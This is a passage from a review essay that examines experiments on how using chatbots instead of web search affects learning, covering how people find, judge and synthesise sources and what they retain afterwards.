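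Automating this step mainly takes away incidental learning, meaning what people pick up without looking for it. Searchers seem to pick up vocabulary for later queries from results they have only scanned. They may also learn which specialists write about a subject and whether those specialists disagree, and they may discover related questions. A student reading about osmosis might come across reverse osmosis, which removes salt from seawater, and understand osmosis better as a result.

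Azzopardi and Roegiest worry that farming could reduce exploratory search and critical thinking. They add that people who keep refining an answer may end up with one that matches what they already believed. People who forage can also choose queries and links that suit them, but they have more chances to run into information that contradicts their beliefs. No study described here has measured how much people learn incidentally while finding material. The loss from automating that step could be small for a narrow question and considerable for someone exploring a new field.

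How much learning a student loses by delegating the search also depends on what the tool returns. A student who asks for six pages about osmosis, including two that explain it differently, still has to read, judge and combine them. If the student asks for a report instead, the tool does those steps too. The evidence that delegating the finding does little harm to learning applies to the first case, and much less to the second.

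People who need to learn how to find material, such as a history student working in an archive, lose more by delegating this step. Bates argued that the searcher with the widest range of techniques can find the most. The student could find material by hand for a few assignments and delegate this step for the rest.

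## Judging and selecting sources

When a student asks a tool for six web pages about osmosis, one may be a university's lecture notes, another a shop's advice on water softeners, and a third a forum post that contradicts the lecture notes. The student still has to judge whether each page bears on the question (relevance), whether there is good reason to believe it (credibility), and whether other sources agree with it, which requires reading at least one other source.

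Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, rate sources from 1 to 4 on each criterion of a common checklist called CRAAP (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). In their example, a social media post gets 4 for currency, 4 for relevance, 3 for purpose because it is slightly biased, 2 for accuracy because its claims lack support, and 1 for authority because the writer has no credentials. The total is a fairly high 14 out of 20, but a careful reader would hesitate to believe the post. Readers therefore have to weigh the criteria and not just add up the scores, because being recent and relevant does not make up for weak evidence.

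Comparing sources can teach the subject as well as the skill of judging. Suppose one page on osmosis states that water moves towards the higher concentration, and another that it moves from higher to lower. They can both be right if the first refers to the concentration of sugar and the second to the concentration of water, so the student cannot settle the conflict by asking which website has the better reputation. Resolving it teaches the student about osmosis, and also that sources sometimes disagree only in their wording. A student who reads only one of the explanations does not have to resolve the conflict.

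Other ways of judging sources teach much less. Choosing a page because it comes from a famous university is quick and requires no thought about osmosis. This is often sensible, especially for beginners, who cannot yet assess the content themselves. Comparing explanations is closer to what Rieh and colleagues call critical learning.

### Eight days of learning about nutrition

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) followed 80 people, recruited online, who were learning about nutrition and meal planning in their own time. The researchers randomly assigned half to ChatGPT and half to Google. The Google group added "-ai" to every query to turn off Google's AI summaries.

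Each morning for eight weekdays, participants received a subtopic, such as how much protein, fat and carbohydrate a balanced meal needs, or how to read a food label. They spent at least ten minutes learning about it with their tool, however they liked, and at least twenty writing a diary entry about how they had done it. The researchers classified what people described, starting from Ellis's behaviours. They excluded the first day, when people were still getting used to the diary, which left 98 entries from the 14 ChatGPT users who finished and 140 from the 21 Google users who finished.

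| Behaviour described in the diary | ChatGPT entries | Google entries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing without a specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Filtering by personal relevance | 44% | 49% |
| Filtering by credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Filtering by the type of information needed | 0% | 10% |
| Returning regularly to particular sources | 0% | 19% |
| Verifying via another source | 3% | 19% |
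| Verifying from prior knowledge | 4% | 3% |

The ChatGPT users judged relevance about as often as the Google users did. For example, one who no longer ate meat focused on the vegetarian foods ChatGPT recommended. But they hardly ever described judging whether sources were credible or agreed with each other. Google users wrote about choosing a result from the National Institutes of Health, or using a Reddit thread for practical tips but not for the science of nutrients. No ChatGPT entry mentioned credibility as a reason for choosing information. Three entries, two of them by the same person, mentioned consulting another source. In three others, users said they intended to check but didn't describe doing so.

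The tools explain part of this difference. A page of results makes people choose and shows them the name of each website, while a chatbot's single answer leaves them less to choose between. The diary method may also contribute, because people can easily report clicking on one result and skipping another but may not think to write down that they doubted a sentence. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as measurements. Even so, 43 Google entries described filtering by credibility and no ChatGPT entry did, a difference too large for reporting alone to explain.

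People who check more do not always check carefully. One Google user described confirming an article by glancing at several other websites. This might catch an obvious error, but someone who does it is unlikely to compare the sites closely enough to learn much about nutrition.

The ChatGPT users also tended to ask questions whose answers are hard to check against other sources. One gave ChatGPT their height, weight and activity level and asked how much of each nutrient to eat. Few websites publish advice for a person of exactly that height and weight. A Google user instead searched for the amounts recommended for a balanced meal. Another ChatGPT user asked this general question but got a personal answer, because ChatGPT had saved their details from the day before. Someone planning their own meals may well want a personal answer, and that day's instructions suggested looking for one.

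What people took away from their searches differed in a similar way. Nearly all the Google entries (97%) described learning facts or principles, such as the share of calories that should come from carbohydrates, compared with 66% of the ChatGPT entries. ChatGPT users were much more likely to get something ready to use, such as a meal plan or shopping list (47% compared with 6%). A reader can check a recommended share of calories against a second website, but there is no obvious way to check a shopping list like this.

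### Did the Google group learn more?

After the eight days, participants took a test scored out of 17. Some questions asked for facts, while others asked participants to interpret a food label, compare two meal plans or plan three days of breakfasts. The ChatGPT users averaged 11.62 and the Google users 12.86.

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). That figure appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only whether ChatGPT users do worse. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.14. Calculated from the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 points in favour of ChatGPT to about 2.9 points in favour of Google.

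Dropouts make the result harder to interpret. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group finished. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the people who stay may differ. Among those who finished, 76% of the Google users had a university or college education, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT users, which could by itself explain a small difference in scores. The two groups did about equally well on a test before the study, but it had only three questions. Dropouts could also have made ChatGPT look better than it is, if the people who found it most frustrating gave up.

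Mittal and colleagues then compared the groups on each of the nine multiple-choice questions and found differences on two. One involved interpreting a yoghurt label. Before the study, 64% of the ChatGPT users and 62% of the Google users answered it correctly. Afterwards, 57% of the ChatGPT users and 95% of the Google users did. The other was about animal and plant sources of protein, and 21% of the ChatGPT users answered it correctly, compared with 57% of the Google users. These tests were exploratory, and neither difference would be significant after a standard correction for nine tests. The p-values were 0.01 and 0.04, and the correction would require one below about 0.006.

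The label result is still interesting because the Google users improved a great deal and the ChatGPT users did not improve at all. The most likely reason is that the ChatGPT users had not seen any real labels. They complained about this in their diaries, and one planned to look for some on Google. For the protein question, the researchers point out that ChatGPT tended to suggest meat. A chatbot that displayed a few labels and mentioned lentils might have closed both gaps without users having to judge any sources.

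Mittal and colleagues conclude that handing over the selection of information reduced people's control over their search and worsened their learning, especially critical learning. The study's diaries are good evidence that people judge sources less when they use ChatGPT, but its test scores are only weak evidence that they learn less. The experiment doesn't show that judging sources less lowered the scores, and the researchers state in their limitations that they make no such causal claim.

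If ChatGPT users did learn less, they may not have noticed. People said they ended their search satisfied in 88% of the ChatGPT entries and 89% of the Google entries. Satisfaction is a poor guide to learning because searching easily creates an illusion of knowledge.

### Web search, a chatbot or both

Learners can use a chatbot and a search engine together. In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) randomly assigned 96 students at a vocational college to three groups of 32. One group used ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3, and could not open web pages. Another used the Bing search engine, which showed no AI answers. The third had both ChatGPT and Bing, in separate browser tabs.

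The students had up to 20 minutes to solve a workplace problem about after-sales rules in online shopping, using conflicting or incomplete information. They then had 10 minutes to solve a new problem of the same type with the same tools. The researchers recorded the students' screens and eye movements, and told all three groups to check important claims and revise their answers where necessary.

| | ChatGPT only | Web only | Both |
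|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Tried to verify a claim with a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Copied AI text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
| Average time for both tasks (minutes) | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Average score on the new problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

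The ChatGPT-only group is at an unfair disadvantage in the first two rows. These students could look only at the source information ChatGPT displayed, and they could verify a claim only by asking ChatGPT for a second source. Students in the other groups could open two independent web pages and compare them.

The group with both tools is more informative, because these students could have accepted ChatGPT's answer and stopped there. But they tried to verify claims at least as often as the web-only group, and finished both tasks more than two minutes sooner. So having a chatbot does not by itself stop people from judging sources. Mittal and colleagues' ChatGPT users were also free to open other websites, but rarely described doing so. The difference may be that only Ma and colleagues told their students to check, an instruction a tool could also give. Those students were also working in a laboratory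 in front of an eye tracker, which probably encouraged good behaviour.

On the new problem, students with both tools scored significantly higher than the ChatGPT-only and web-only groups. The difference between those two groups was not significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Graders did not know which group a student was in, but they marked source quality as well as accuracy, completeness of argument and application to the new case. If these four marks counted equally towards a score out of 100, scoring two marks lower (out of five) on source quality would be enough to produce the whole ten-point gap between the ChatGPT-only group and the group with both tools.

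Ma and colleagues describe the second problem as a test of near transfer, meaning transfer to a similar situation. But the researchers acknowledge that, because the students still had their tools, the scores do not show what the students could have done without them.

The study offers some evidence that comparing sources helps. Students who tried to verify a claim with a second source scored higher on the new problem, even after the researchers adjusted for group and experience with the tools. The number of sources a student clicked on made no reliable difference once the analysis included verification. The pattern was the same among the 64 students who had web access, for whom verifying meant opening and comparing at least two independent pages.

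This fits the idea that people benefit from comparing sources rather than just opening them. But it is only a correlation, and the graders rewarded good sources directly. Trust had no clear relationship with scores, although students who trusted their tools more were less likely to verify anything.

### Can citations make checking easier?

Many chatbots now place links next to their claims. A defender of chatbots could argue that this makes judging sources easier than it is in a web search, because readers don't have to find the evidence themselves and can spend the time they save assessing it.

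*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on checking AI answers, gives this argument some support. The researchers showed people facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. They made about 30% of the facts wrong, for example by changing a study's location from Scotland to Canada. One group checked the facts against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that best matched each fact, and a third against an explanation written by an LLM.

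People who saw the three paragraphs worked faster than those who had the whole article, and their judgements were about as accurate, though the full article may still work best for complicated facts. People who saw the LLM's explanation were also fast, but they missed more of the errors. A tool therefore seems to help readers when it shows them the relevant part of the source, but not when it gives them an argument for its own answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes chatbot designs that take the first approach by opening a panel of excerpts from the cited page when the reader clicks on a citation.

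Checking was the only task Irons and colleagues gave people. Outside a laboratory, readers have to decide to check, and they usually do not. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The 1% may be a little too low because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the summaries weeks after the searches.

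In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) found that people were more likely to click through to other websites when Google's summaries were hidden. A browser extension hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. Random assignment addresses the possibility that Google shows summaries mostly for questions that people would not have researched further anyway. In the main comparison, which involved 770 people, 72% of searches that triggered a summary ended without a click to another website when people could see it, compared with 54% when it was hidden. The number of searches people made did not change.

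The summaries themselves therefore reduce visits to websites. Gholami and colleagues found more website visits in sessions with summaries, but their browsing records are weaker evidence than this experiment, in which random assignment removes differences in the kinds of question people ask. It is less clear how much judging of sources was lost, since many of the missing visits may have been for something trivial, such as a shop's opening hours.

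People seem to open chatbots' citations more often than those in Google's summaries, but still not often. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, a task that would naturally involve checking references. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, whose references students clicked on about 12% of the time and hovered over about 22% of the time. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked citations in about 10% of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976).

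Surveys give higher figures. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% used chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten of those users said they always or often click through. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British study for a publishers' trade body in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

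These surveys may be consistent with the behavioural studies, since someone who opens a link in one answer out of ten may well think of themselves as a person who clicks through. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, 44% of people who click from chatbots to news said they wanted to verify facts and 43% to check the source. These shares are higher than among users of search engines or social media.

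### Citations that nobody opens

Leaving a citation unopened can be reasonable. Checking every claim about how long to boil an egg would waste time, and the more accurate chatbots become, the less often people will find errors by checking. The problem is that people seem to treat the mere presence of links as a reason to believe an answer.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which links made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* included answers with randomly chosen citations. People rarely checked citations, but when they checked these, they trusted the answers no more than answers with no citations.

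The number of links is not a good sign of accuracy either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models instructed to cite their sources. The models did so in 85% to 98% of their answers, but those that cited most consistently were not reliably the most accurate.

An AI tool may not select better sources than a search engine would. In an analysis of 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025, *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI search linked to fewer highly credible websites and more low-credibility ones than traditional search did. In 2025, Ouyang and Narechania found large differences between chatbots, whose references had average CRAAP scores ranging from 11.65 to 15.48 out of 20. Even the highest average was not far above the score of the dubious social media post. Newer systems may choose better sources, but a reader can't tell without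 opening the links.

Opening every link in a chatbot's answer shows a reader whether the chatbot reported its sources correctly, but not whether other good sources disagree. A student might read that water moves towards the higher concentration, click on the link and find the same statement there. The citation is accurate, but the student has not seen a page that says water moves towards the lower concentration, and so has no reason to ask what "concentration" means. To find such a page, the student has to ask the chatbot for a source that explains osmosis differently, or search separately.

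## Putting the material together

A student who finds two pages that explain osmosis differently, and trusts both, still has to combine them into one explanation. This is synthesis, the last of the four steps. A chatbot does it before the student sees anything, so the student may not realise there was anything to combine.

### What a reader does with two sources

Suppose someone is deciding whether to use a sunscreen with mineral nanoparticles, tiny particles of zinc oxide or titanium dioxide that reflect ultraviolet light. A manufacturer's website (fictional, like the other texts in this example) reads: "Our cream stays on the surface of healthy skin. A coating makes the particles even safer, and they have no known harmful effects." A consumer group's leaflet reads: "The risks of nanoparticles are still uncertain. You can inhale them from a spray, and they may get in through damaged skin."

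The two texts seem to disagree about whether there is a risk. To reconcile them, the reader has to notice a difference that neither text mentions: the manufacturer is writing about a cream on healthy skin, while the leaflet's specific worries are about sprays and damaged skin. The reader may also remember that their daughter has eczema, and decide to keep the cream off the affected skin and not buy the spray. Putting this into words could help the reader notice that some uncertainty remains, because the leaflet also calls the risks uncertain in general, not only for sprays or damaged skin.

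A chatbot might answer the same question with "Sunscreens with nanoparticles are generally considered safe on healthy skin. Avoid sprays, and don't use them on broken skin." This is a fair summary, and it leaves the reader much less to do.

| Part of synthesis | With the two texts | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the main points | Decide that cream or spray matters more than the coating | Nothing to choose, since the coating is gone |
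| Reconciling the sources | Work out that they describe different products and different skin | No visible disagreement |
| Linking to prior knowledge | Remember the daughter's eczema | The same, unless the reader mentioned it in the question |
| Restating | Find words for the conclusion | Optional, since the wording is there to copy |

Research on reading explains why this work might matter. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig et al., 2026) draws on a 1988 model by the psychologist Walter Kintsch, in which readers understand a text at several levels. They take in its wording, then the ideas it states, and then build what Kintsch called a situation model, which includes what they infer. These inferences connect parts of the text to each other or to what the reader already knows.

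Someone can understand every idea in the chatbot's reply without building much of a situation model. To work out that a loose powder might raise the same problem as a spray, a reader needs to have thought about why sprays are a worry, not just memorised "avoid sprays". But people can still think this through after reading a summary, and the time the summary saves could help them do so. Researchers therefore have to test what people do with summaries.

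### Advice written from links and from summaries

Two marketing professors, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, ran the largest test so far. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports their seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. They predicted that people who learn about a topic from an LLM's summary develop shallower knowledge than people who learn from web links, because those who read the summary do not have to find and combine sources themselves. They also predicted that the LLM group would feel less invested in any advice they gave on the topic, and would give poorer advice. They preregistered all seven experiments, according to New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025).

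In the basic task, participants imagined that a friend wanted to know how to plant a vegetable garden, learned about it with either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the friend some advice (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

With such a simple comparison, the two groups could differ for many reasons. ChatGPT might have given worse gardening tips, for example, or people might have taken Google more seriously. Later experiments changed the task to address some of these explanations.

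| Experiment | Participants | What it was designed to test |
|---|---|---|
| Google or ChatGPT, with any queries people liked | 1,104 | Whether there is a difference at all |
| One query each, then the same results as links or as a summary | 1,979 | Whether the difference remains when the facts are the same |
| Google's links or Google's AI Overview, on leading a healthier life | Not stated by Hedrih | Whether it remains when the platform is the same |
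| ChatGPT with links to web sources | About 800 | Whether it remains when sources are one click away |
| Readers' ratings of the advice | 1,501 | Whether other people notice a difference |

People who learned from summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and put less thought and time into their advice. They also felt less ownership of the advice. What they wrote was shorter and more alike from person to person, and it referred to fewer concrete facts.

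The readers in the last experiment did not know where the advice had come from. They rated the advice from LLM users as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*, 2025).

Adding links to ChatGPT's answers made little difference. About one in four people clicked on at least one, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, and the group as a whole still reported shallower knowledge. Because most people opened none of the links, the experiment tested the effect of offering sources rather than of reading them. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, who did not take part in the research, told Science News Explores that following links or checking facts would give people some of the benefits of a web search.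 He thinks the experiments show that people do not naturally use LLMs as well as they could.

Hedrih reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and samples this large can reveal very small ones. With 1,979 people in two equal groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is a quarter of a point on a 10-point test with a standard deviation of 2 points. The consistency across experiments is good evidence that summaries changed what people wrote, but the change may have been small.

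### What the advice shows about learning

The researchers inferred what participants knew mainly from the advice participants wrote and their reports about their own learning. The university wrote in its press release that people who used summaries "retained less", but neither advice nor self-reports measure retention.

Short advice can come from someone who knows little or from someone who knows plenty but doesn't make the effort to write it down. People who have just read a compact list of tips may also think their friend wants a compact list. Participants' lower reported effort is equally consistent with shallow knowledge and with these two other explanations. A quiz on soil, spacing and watering would have helped to tell them apart.

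The finding that the advice was more alike is also hard to interpret. People who all read one summary start from the same material, while people given links may open different pages, even if they all get the same results. The similarity is a reason to worry about millions of people getting similar answers, but an individual gardener may know just as much as before.

Self-reported learning is even weaker evidence. Searching inflated people's self-ratings in experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, so the Google users may have believed they had learned more partly because they had searched. Yun claims less than the press release does, saying that how people encounter information "shapes metacognition", which is a claim about their sense of knowing.

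The readers' ratings avoid this problem because the readers hadn't done a search they could feel good about. But they judged texts, and a longer text with more facts probably looks more informative and trustworthy. The writers must have found those facts somewhere, so the ratings do suggest that people who used links had more material available when they wrote. The ratings don't show how much of that material people understood or would remember a week later.

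Another concern is that participants were paid the same however good their advice was, as Hedrih notes. Someone who wants to finish quickly can stop after reading one summary, but with a page of links they have to open a few before they have anything to write. Part of the difference may therefore come from the minimum effort each tool requires. Someone about to dig up their own lawn might read further with either tool.

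The vegetable garden belonged to an imaginary friend, but Hedrih adds that later experiments produced the same results with topics of high personal relevance to the participants. This addresses the concern about the imaginary friend better than the concern about pay, since people can care about their health and still hurry through a paid task. But plenty of learning outside laboratories also happens without much motivation, as when a pupil does compulsory homework, and in that respect it resembles the work of paid participants on Prolific.

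Finally, the summary group spent less time learning, and Melumad and Yun treat this as part of the harm. If people learned a little less in much less time, the summary might have been the more efficient way to learn, and they could have used the time saved to learn something else. To separate the effects of synthesis and time, an experiment would need both groups to study for equally long.

### Fewer arguments after the same twenty minutes

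An earlier and much smaller experiment did this. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) randomly assigned 91 students at a German university to use Google or ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time. They had exactly 20 minutes to research whether a fictitious friend should worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They knew they would then have to write a recommendation without notes, web pages or the chat, so the task included a short memory test.

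After searching but before writing, students rated their extraneous load, their intrinsic load (the part that comes from the subject itself) and their germane load (the effort of organising what they learn and connecting it to what they already know). Germane load is therefore the closest of the three to synthesis. Two graders then counted how many of seven relevant arguments each student had used. One of these arguments was that sprays are risky because people could inhale the particles.

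| Measure | Google | ChatGPT | Share of variation explained by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous load (1 to 7) | 3.96 | 3.00 | 9% |
| Intrinsic load (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 3.16 | 15% |
| Germane load (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 3.14 | 27% |
| Relevant arguments (out of 7) | 1.87 | 1.20 | 11% |

The Google users gave, on average, about two-thirds of an argument more than the other group. This is a fairly large effect, roughly 0.7 standard deviations, although nobody in either group gave more than four. All four differences were statistically significant.

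Stadler and colleagues describe the ChatGPT users' reasoning as lower in quality, but the score is a count, so a list of unconnected arguments scores higher than one careful paragraph about inhaling particles. Students also got credit both for writing that there are few or no known risks and for writing that the risks are high or uncertain, so they could earn points by mentioning a conflict they had not resolved. The Google users remembered more of the debate, but the experiment shows less about whether they had connected what they remembered.

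Using ChatGPT did not push people towards the same conclusion. Of the 44 ChatGPT users, 28 recommended the sunscreen and 9 advised against it. Of the 47 Google users, 24 recommended it and 15 advised against it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The load ratings suggest that ChatGPT removed both useless and useful effort, but they are hard to interpret. Both groups had the same subject and similar scores on a knowledge test, so their intrinsic load should have been about the same, yet the ChatGPT group rated it lower. Either ChatGPT gave students a simpler version of the debate, or students could not tell the kinds of load apart when they rated them. The ratings did tend to rise and fall together, which fits the second explanation. The sample question for germane load is also ambiguous, because students could agree that it was difficult to connect the central content either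 because they were working hard at it or because they were lost.

In an exploratory analysis, Stadler and colleagues concluded that the difference in germane load fully explained the difference in arguments. The evidence that it explained all of the difference is weak. They estimated the part explained by germane load at 0.15 and the remaining part at 0.19. The remaining part was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but that does not show it was zero. The students also reported their own germane load, and the researchers did not control it, so students who were more interested in sunscreen may have both worked harder and remembered more.

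The researchers did not study the chat logs either. If sprays never appeared in GPT-3.5's answers, its users could hardly have remembered that argument, however hard they thought. The one-query experiment by Melumad and Yun avoids this problem by giving both groups the same facts, but it let people stop early. Stadler and colleagues fixed the time but not the facts. Each study partly makes up for the other's gap, but only an experiment that fixed both time and facts could rule out both explanations at once.

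Fixing the time also has a drawback. Stadler and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT users may have needed much less than 20 minutes, in which case some of them probably sat and waited. A teacher could have given those students something useful to do.

### Taking notes on a single text

In both studies, the tool took over some of the finding and judging as well as the synthesis. Kreijkes and colleagues removed the finding and judging by giving secondary school pupils the texts to learn. Each pupil studied two passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every pupil used a chatbot (GPT-3.5 Turbo, set up to help with the text) for one passage. For the other, 184 pupils took notes instead, and 160 both took notes and used the chatbot.

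The researchers recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven schools in England and analysed the results of 344. Three days later, the pupils took an unannounced test. Some questions asked for facts in the text. Others required pupils to connect ideas from different parts of the text or infer something it did not state. Pupils also wrote down everything they could remember.

| Average score after three days | Chatbot | Notes only | Chatbot (other group) | Chatbot and notes |
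|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (out of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Pupils did better on all three measures when they took notes, by 0.44 standard deviations for facts, 0.38 for comprehension and 0.21 for free recall. Combining notes with the chatbot gave a smaller advantage over the chatbot alone, of 0.13 for facts and 0.14 for comprehension, and none for free recall. Note-takers spent about a minute longer on the text, but time on the task did not predict scores, and adjusting for it did not change the results.

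This is some of the best evidence that handling material oneself matters for retention, because pupils were tested after a delay and without the chatbot. It also fits the generation effect, since note-takers produce at least some of the words themselves. Most importantly for synthesis, pupils who took notes had to decide what to write down, while those with the chatbot could ask it for the key points.

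But the experiment had no group that only read the passages, so it cannot show whether the chatbot harmed learning. The researchers left that group out partly because they could not recruit enough pupils and partly because they assumed that pupils would learn more from almost any activity than from reading alone. If they were right, the chatbot helped pupils learn and notes helped them more. The pupils also had more practice taking notes. About half said they often or always took notes when reading for school, while about 15% said the same of using an LLM.

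Notes helped about as much with remembering facts as with comprehension. If they helped mainly by getting pupils to connect ideas, the gain should have been larger on the questions that required connections. Perhaps taking notes simply made pupils pay attention to each sentence.

The weaker result for notes combined with the chatbot is harder to explain. Pupils sent about 6 messages to the chatbot when they also took notes, compared with about 9 when they had only the chatbot, so they were dividing the same few minutes between two activities. Kreijkes and colleagues had expected that this might make each less effective. They warn that the comparison between the two kinds of note-taking is less reliable than the others because it involves different pupils.

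Pupils rated the chatbot as more helpful than notes for understanding and learning the text. In the group that tried both separately, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes. The few who preferred the chatbot alone to the chatbot with notes most often gave as their reason that the chatbot did the work for them.

### Brain recordings during essay writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a much more famous study, appears to show the loss in people's brain activity. Fifty-four people wrote essays over three sessions with an LLM, a search engine or no tool, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the LLM wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The researchers reported that the LLM group had the weakest connectivity (a measure of how closely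 activity in different parts of the brain is linked), felt the least ownership of its essays and was the worst at quoting from them.

The study provides little evidence about synthesis. Someone who cannot quote a sentence that a chatbot wrote may still understand the argument, and the low sense of ownership may be accurate. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add that the researchers asked people about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but did not report the answers.

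Stanković and colleagues also calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That standard is demanding, but the study falls well short of it, with only 18 people per group and 18 altogether in the last session. It ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how it corrected for so many. Its results section and discussion also contradict each other on which group quoted more correctly in the fourth session.

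The brain measure is open to interpretation. The "significant connections" are those that were stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have less active brains. Low connectivity could also reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy.

People who used a search engine were no worse at quoting their essays than people who used no tools. They had delegated much of the finding but still wrote the essays themselves. This result is mildly relevant to the four steps, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect of using the search engine.

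Two other studies of students who wrote with AI help did not find a clear loss later. In *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, a randomised trial with 50 undergraduates, those who had used an LLM scored about the same as the others on an essay written without one 14 days later. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* (Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin, 2025) found no notable difference in exam scores among students who had written a report alone, with an LLM's help, or by approving an LLM's text, but the students had chosen which method to use.

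### Summaries that come with the material

In several studies, summaries did not measurably harm learning, or even improved it. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on where people look when they use AI-generated material, describes an experiment in which people who watched an educational video with an AI-written summary or an AI-drawn mind map did better on an immediate test than those who had only the video. In another experiment in the review, adding AI-generated summaries to digital stories improved people's scores after reading.

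These people had both the summary and the original. They can use the summary to see what is important before or while they work through the details, as they would use textbook headings, and to check their own understanding. The participants in Melumad and Yun's experiments mostly had the summary instead of the original, and when they also had links to the originals, about three-quarters opened none.

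Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, had people search the web with or without a chatbot, then tested their memory. Mental workload and search strategies differed between the groups, but memory scores were similar. The researchers conclude that how people interact with a tool affects learning more than the tool does. The similar scores count against the idea that lower workload always means less learning, though they don't prove that the chatbot was harmless.

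### How strong the case is

The evidence that people lose something by delegating a step is strongest for synthesis, though it is weak for the other steps. The better experiments on finding material suggest little or no loss, and studies of asking questions and judging sources have not clearly shown that chatbot users learn less.

For synthesis, by contrast, randomized experiments with thousands of participants found that people who started from a summary had less to say when they had to explain the topic. This was true even when both groups received the same facts. Stadler and colleagues found a fairly large difference in the same direction when people had equal time and wrote from memory.

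No experiment has completely isolated synthesis. In the one-query experiment, people with links also had to choose which pages to open and decide what to believe, so some of their advantage could have come from judging. Kreijkes and colleagues removed finding and judging, but their pupils worked with one text at a time and had no conflicting sources to reconcile. Working out why two trustworthy sources seem to disagree is the part of synthesis most likely to teach people something, and it remains almost untested.

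The evidence is also much better for what people can explain soon after a search than for what they still know later. A delay could make the loss larger, as it did for the students who kept rereading in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments. Or the extra facts that Google users picked up could fade within days. To find out, researchers would need to give two groups the same conflicting sources and the same amount of time, have one group combine the sources themselves while the other also reads a ready summary, and test everyone a week later.

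## What experiments find when a whole search is handed over

Nobody seems to have run that exact experiment, but several researchers have compared whole searches, and some tested people again after a delay. In these studies, one group works with a chatbot and another works with a search engine or a textbook. Because the chatbot takes over several steps at once, the results show whether people who hand over most of a search end up knowing less, but not which step matters.

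### Textbooks, Google and ChatGPT

After surveying educators, Yang and colleagues ran an early direct test. They had 92 students at a Korean university study three unfamiliar topics (the solar system, statistical sampling and databases) on three separate days. Each student used textbooks on one day, Google on another and ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the third. The researchers varied which tool went with which topic. In each session, students had 40 minutes to study, 5 to review their notes and 20 to draw a concept map. They then answered nine multiple-choice questions, and answered the same questions in a different order two weeks later.

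Maps that students drew after using ChatGPT contained an average of 23.8 concepts, compared with 18.7 after using textbooks, a difference of just over half a standard deviation. The ChatGPT maps also had more links between concepts (32.8 versus 25.7), but they were no deeper. To judge whether the links made sense, the researchers checked how many of them other students had also drawn, and found no difference between the tools. This check is rough because it counts a mistake as correct if many students share it.

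On the test immediately after studying, students did worse with textbooks than with Google or ChatGPT, and the researchers reported no difference between Google and ChatGPT. Handing over most of the work of finding information to Google therefore raised scores, but also handing over the later steps to ChatGPT had no detectable further effect.

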